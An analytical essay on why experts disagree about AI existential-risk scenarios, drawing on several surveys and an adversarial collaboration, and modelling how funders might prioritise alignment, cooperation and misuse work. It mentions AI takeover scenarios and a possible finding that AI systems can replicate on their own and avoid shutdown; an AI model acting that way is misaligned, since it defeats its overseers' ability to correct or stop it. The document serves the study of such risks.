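The respondents may have expected AI to develop in different ways. Someone who expects a sudden jump in capabilities has reason to expect the single-superintelligence scenario, while someone who expects gradual progress under heavy competition has more reason to expect *What failure looks like* or a war. If alignment turns out to be easy, AI systems will mostly do what their operators want, and more of the remaining danger will come from the operators. Specialists were openly arguing about these questions in 2020,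 yet at least five respondents gave one scenario a probability of 70 per cent or more.

A later experiment shows that informed people can still disagree about AI risk after long discussion. Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, brought together 11 sceptics, mostly forecasters with outstanding records, and 11 domain experts who were worried. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of growing public and political attention to AI risk, so the discussion did not cause all of that fall.

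Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap. The groups differed over how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, and how well society would respond. The takeover scenarios differ on similar questions. But the participants were chosen because they disagreed about the size of the risk, whereas the 2020 respondents disagreed about its form.

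Another possibility is that many respondents had no firm view to report. Their median confidence was low, and most of the scenarios had received little scrutiny. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates the problem with a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on as many as four. Someone who knows only this could reasonably answer one in six if asked how confident to be that a star will come up, but four in six if asked whether a star *could* come up. Similarly, two researchers who knew equally little about a scenario could give it 15 and 60 per cent without disagreeing about any fact. Asking each for the lowest and highest probabilities they consider reasonable would help, because wide ranges that overlap suggest ignorance, while narrow ranges that don't overlap suggest a real dispute.

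Some of the spread may also reflect the overlapping descriptions, if people recorded the same expected catastrophe under different options. Respondents may have differed over what counts as a catastrophe, too. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on how guests on the Lex Fridman podcast argue about AI, sorts disagreements into disputes over definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. People could disagree about Part 1 of *What failure looks like* on moral premises alone, since some would accept a comfortable future in which humans have lost part of their influence and others would call it a disaster.

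Finally, people may worry most about what they work on. Their worries could also influence what they choose to work on, for example if people who fear war choose careers in policy.

These explanations predict different results if someone repeated the survey with small changes.

| Explanation | Same people, a month later | Clearer options, with examples | Comparison by profession |
|---|---|---|---|
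| Different expectations about AI | Similar answers | Spread remains | Wide spread within each profession |
| Too little study | Answers move around | Spread remains | Wide spread within each profession |
| Overlapping descriptions | Similar answers, if people keep to their first reading | Spread shrinks | Wide spread within each profession |
| Respondents' own fields | Similar answers | Spread remains | Narrow within each profession, wide between them |

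Only the last column has any data. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander reported a gap of roughly five percentage points between technical and policy people. A gap that size could explain at most 4 per cent of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in the answers for "Superintelligence", even if the respondents were evenly split between the two groups.

Field of work may explain differences between communities better than differences within one. A bias that everyone in a field shares would shift that field's averages without adding to the spread within it. In IST's 2026 survey of national-security practitioners, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 72 per cent of respondents put misuse by adversaries among their top three threats. However, the question was about threats to US national security, which directs attention to hostile people and states.

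### More work on scenarios

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett concluded that exploring the scenarios in more detail would be very valuable. They wanted researchers to analyse the less familiar scenarios and look for new ones, partly because "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than other scenarios with similar average probability estimates.

Similar averages are not enough to support this conclusion. Suppose the total risk is 10 per cent and a funder can afford one programme, which halves the risk from one of six scenarios. If all six are equally likely and no research could reveal anything more, the programme lowers the total risk by 0.83 percentage points whichever scenario the funder picks. Now suppose that the experts are split into six camps, each favouring a different scenario, and that one camp is right, so its scenario accounts for the whole 10 per cent. A funder who guesses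 has a one in six chance of picking that scenario, so the expected reduction is again 0.83 points. But if research first identified the right camp, the reduction would be 5 points. The experts' average answers are the same in both cases, but research into which scenario is most likely would help the funder only in the second.

The disagreement is therefore a better argument for scenario research than the averages are, provided that research can settle it. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett granted that it might not, since considerable disagreement remained after earlier attempts to clarify these issues, which could mean that progress is difficult. But they argued that little effort had gone into this work so far and that plenty of easy work was left.

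The experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues gives some support to the more pessimistic view. Participants looked for questions that would change their minds once answered, mostly by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities such as replicating on their own and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues noted that a small effect is likely whenever people disagree a lot, because they would probably disagree less already if one question could resolve much of the dispute.

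This is a reason to doubt that a few more debates will produce agreement. It is weaker evidence against the usefulness of scenario research, because writing out a neglected scenario gives people something new to evaluate. Even if they still disagreed about how likely the scenario is, they might discover that it depends on a bad assumption or that one precaution would prevent it.

### Discounting the overall estimates

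Shah (2021), in *[AN #152]: How we’ve overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, summarised the scenario survey together with Rob Bensinger's survey on the overall size of the risk. Rohin Shah called Bensinger's numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and told readers not to cite them as showing that experts predict a 30 per cent chance of doom. Shah considered the disagreement over scenarios another reason not to take those numbers too seriously.

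The reasoning is sound if people reach their total by adding up scenarios. Suppose two researchers both put the total risk at 20 per cent. The first attributes all of it to a single superintelligence and considers a gradual loss of control impossible, while the second believes the reverse. Their agreement on 20 per cent is a coincidence. The risk is zero if both are right about the scenario they dismiss, and it could be 40 per cent if both are right about the one they fear.

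But some researchers may start from a general argument, such as the difficulty of controlling systems more capable than oneself, and then divide the total among scenarios. They could then disagree about every scenario and still share a good reason for the total. To find out whether respondents reason this way, a surveyor could ask how far their total would fall if they became certain that the scenario they consider most likely was impossible. A researcher who adds up scenarios would subtract that scenario's whole share, while one who starts from a general argument would subtract little because they would expect a takeover to happen another way. Neither 2021 write-up reports an answer to such a question.

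Shah's advice is also about how much confidence to place in an estimate, not whether to raise or lower it. Disagreement about scenarios makes a 30 per cent estimate less reliable, but it doesn't show that the true figure is lower.

### From scenarios to fields of work

In March 2023, Maxime Riche used the results to compare fields of research in a comment under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Riche matched each scenario with the field that would make it less likely, then compared the scenarios' probabilities. By this measure, improving cooperation was about half as important as solving the hard version of AI alignment, and work on partial or naive alignment was about as important as alignment itself. "Important" here refers only to the size of the problem, not to how easy progress would be or how many people already work on it.

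Clarke doubted that the survey could support such conclusions, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and fields of work did not correspond one-to-one with scenarios. Riche replied that uncertainty might justify spreading money across fields or seeking better estimates, but did not justify discarding the figures when nobody had more reliable ones. Riche also thought the three takeover scenarios overlapped little with war and misuse.

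Riche has the stronger argument about uncertainty. A funder who trusts all the respondents equally can reasonably start from their average, no matter how unsure each of them was. Clarke's last objection is more serious, and Riche accepted that a more precise model would help. Clarke expected some kinds of cooperation to make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely, and an effect like that can reverse the ranking.

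Suppose the total risk is again 10 per cent, with 5 percentage points from misaligned takeover, 3 from war and 2 from misuse. Three programmes cost the same, and each cuts the risk from a different scenario by a fifth. The programme aimed at war, an agreement between rival states, also cuts the risk of takeover by a tenth, because the rivals feel less pressure to deploy unsafe systems.

| Programme | Cut in takeover risk | Cut in war risk | Cut in misuse risk | Total cut |
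|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 points |
| Agreement between rival states | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.1 points |
| Security against misuse | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 points |

The agreement does slightly more good than alignment research, although matching each programme with only one scenario would put alignment research well ahead, by 5 to 3. The agreement stays ahead as long as it cuts takeover risk by more than 8 per cent, but the 2020 survey doesn't help estimate how large the cut would be. Side effects can also be harmful. If alignment research made AI systems more obedient to malicious users and so raised the risk of misuse by a tenth, its total would fall to 0.8 points.

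The totals also assume that a world saved from one scenario doesn't then succumb to another. Alexander had expected war and misuse to rank higher in the survey because people might destroy the world with AI before the stranger scenarios had time to happen. If so, work on the later scenarios helps only in worlds that survive the earlier ones. However, Riche tried a model in which some scenarios came first and got similar results.

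Riche ended by asking whether the survey at least showed that technical alignment, AI governance, cooperation and limiting misuse were all within a factor of ten of one another in importance. This is probably true of the group average, but it is not true of many individual respondents. Someone who gives one scenario 70 per cent and another 5 per cent thinks the first is 14 times as likely. Even for the average, a tenfold difference could justify very different budgets, and particular projects may differ in effectiveness by more than that. Clarke made this point more broadly, arguing that it made little sense to compare "improving cooperation" with "hard AI alignment" and preferring to compare specific plans. Riche answered that high-level comparisons took so much less effort that they were good enough for now.

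### Asking about resources directly

Surveyors can ask researchers directly what they would fund, as Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* did in October and November 2022. It went to 229 people the organisers believed were knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 replied. They said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and described their main plan for managing advanced AI well. Questions about particular goals are closer than questions about scenarios to the comparison Clarke recommended.

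In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading people in work on existential risk, answered a survey about existential risks and the resources devoted to them. The organisers published results from the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. For each of several risks, they also rated whether people working on existential risk should devote more or fewer resources to it "on the current margin", from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

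Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, a slight preference for less work on it. AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to set up a regime such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Only 15 per cent chose technical AI safety research when asked to name up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, ranking it tenth of 14.

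The attendees who gave these answers may still have worried about misaligned AI. A person can consider it the largest danger and still think the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, because misalignment already gets more attention. One respondent explicitly prioritized the risks that seemed most neglected. In the 2020 survey, the typical share given to misuse, which includes some of the same authoritarian futures, was no higher than those given to the takeover scenarios. The two surveys covered different people in different years, so they can't show a change of mind, but the 2020 shares would have poorly predicted the spending preferences of 2026.

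The average of −0.14 is also fragile, since it would have been neutral if about eight respondents had each answered one step higher. It combines respondents who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032, who leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, with those who expected it later, who leaned clearly towards less. (The form defined artificial general intelligence as AI that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy.) One would expect this pattern if people's priorities follow from their views about how AI will develop.

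One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, recommended memos in which prominent members of that group argued for more attention to human takeover, and then reported agreement among leaders. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. Another commenter listed several groups that such an event might under-represent, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers.

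An organiser accepted that the guests were a selected group and that some had answered after reading the memos and the agenda. But the organiser thought many had answered before engaging with either, and noted that the memo site soon ranked memos by attendees' votes instead of the organisers' choices. If the organisers kept a record of when each reply arrived, they could compare early answers with late ones to test whether the reading influenced them. They couldn't use this comparison to test the effect of the invitations, which had shaped the group before anyone answered.

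The critic also found the question confusing. Some respondents may have imagined a fixed budget, in which more for one risk means less for another, while others may have wanted every budget to grow. A slightly negative average could then reflect how many people had a fixed budget in mind. Naming a sum and a few specific projects would remove most of this ambiguity. One respondent similarly complained that the answer to the question on sub-fields depended heavily on who was giving the money and how they distributed it.
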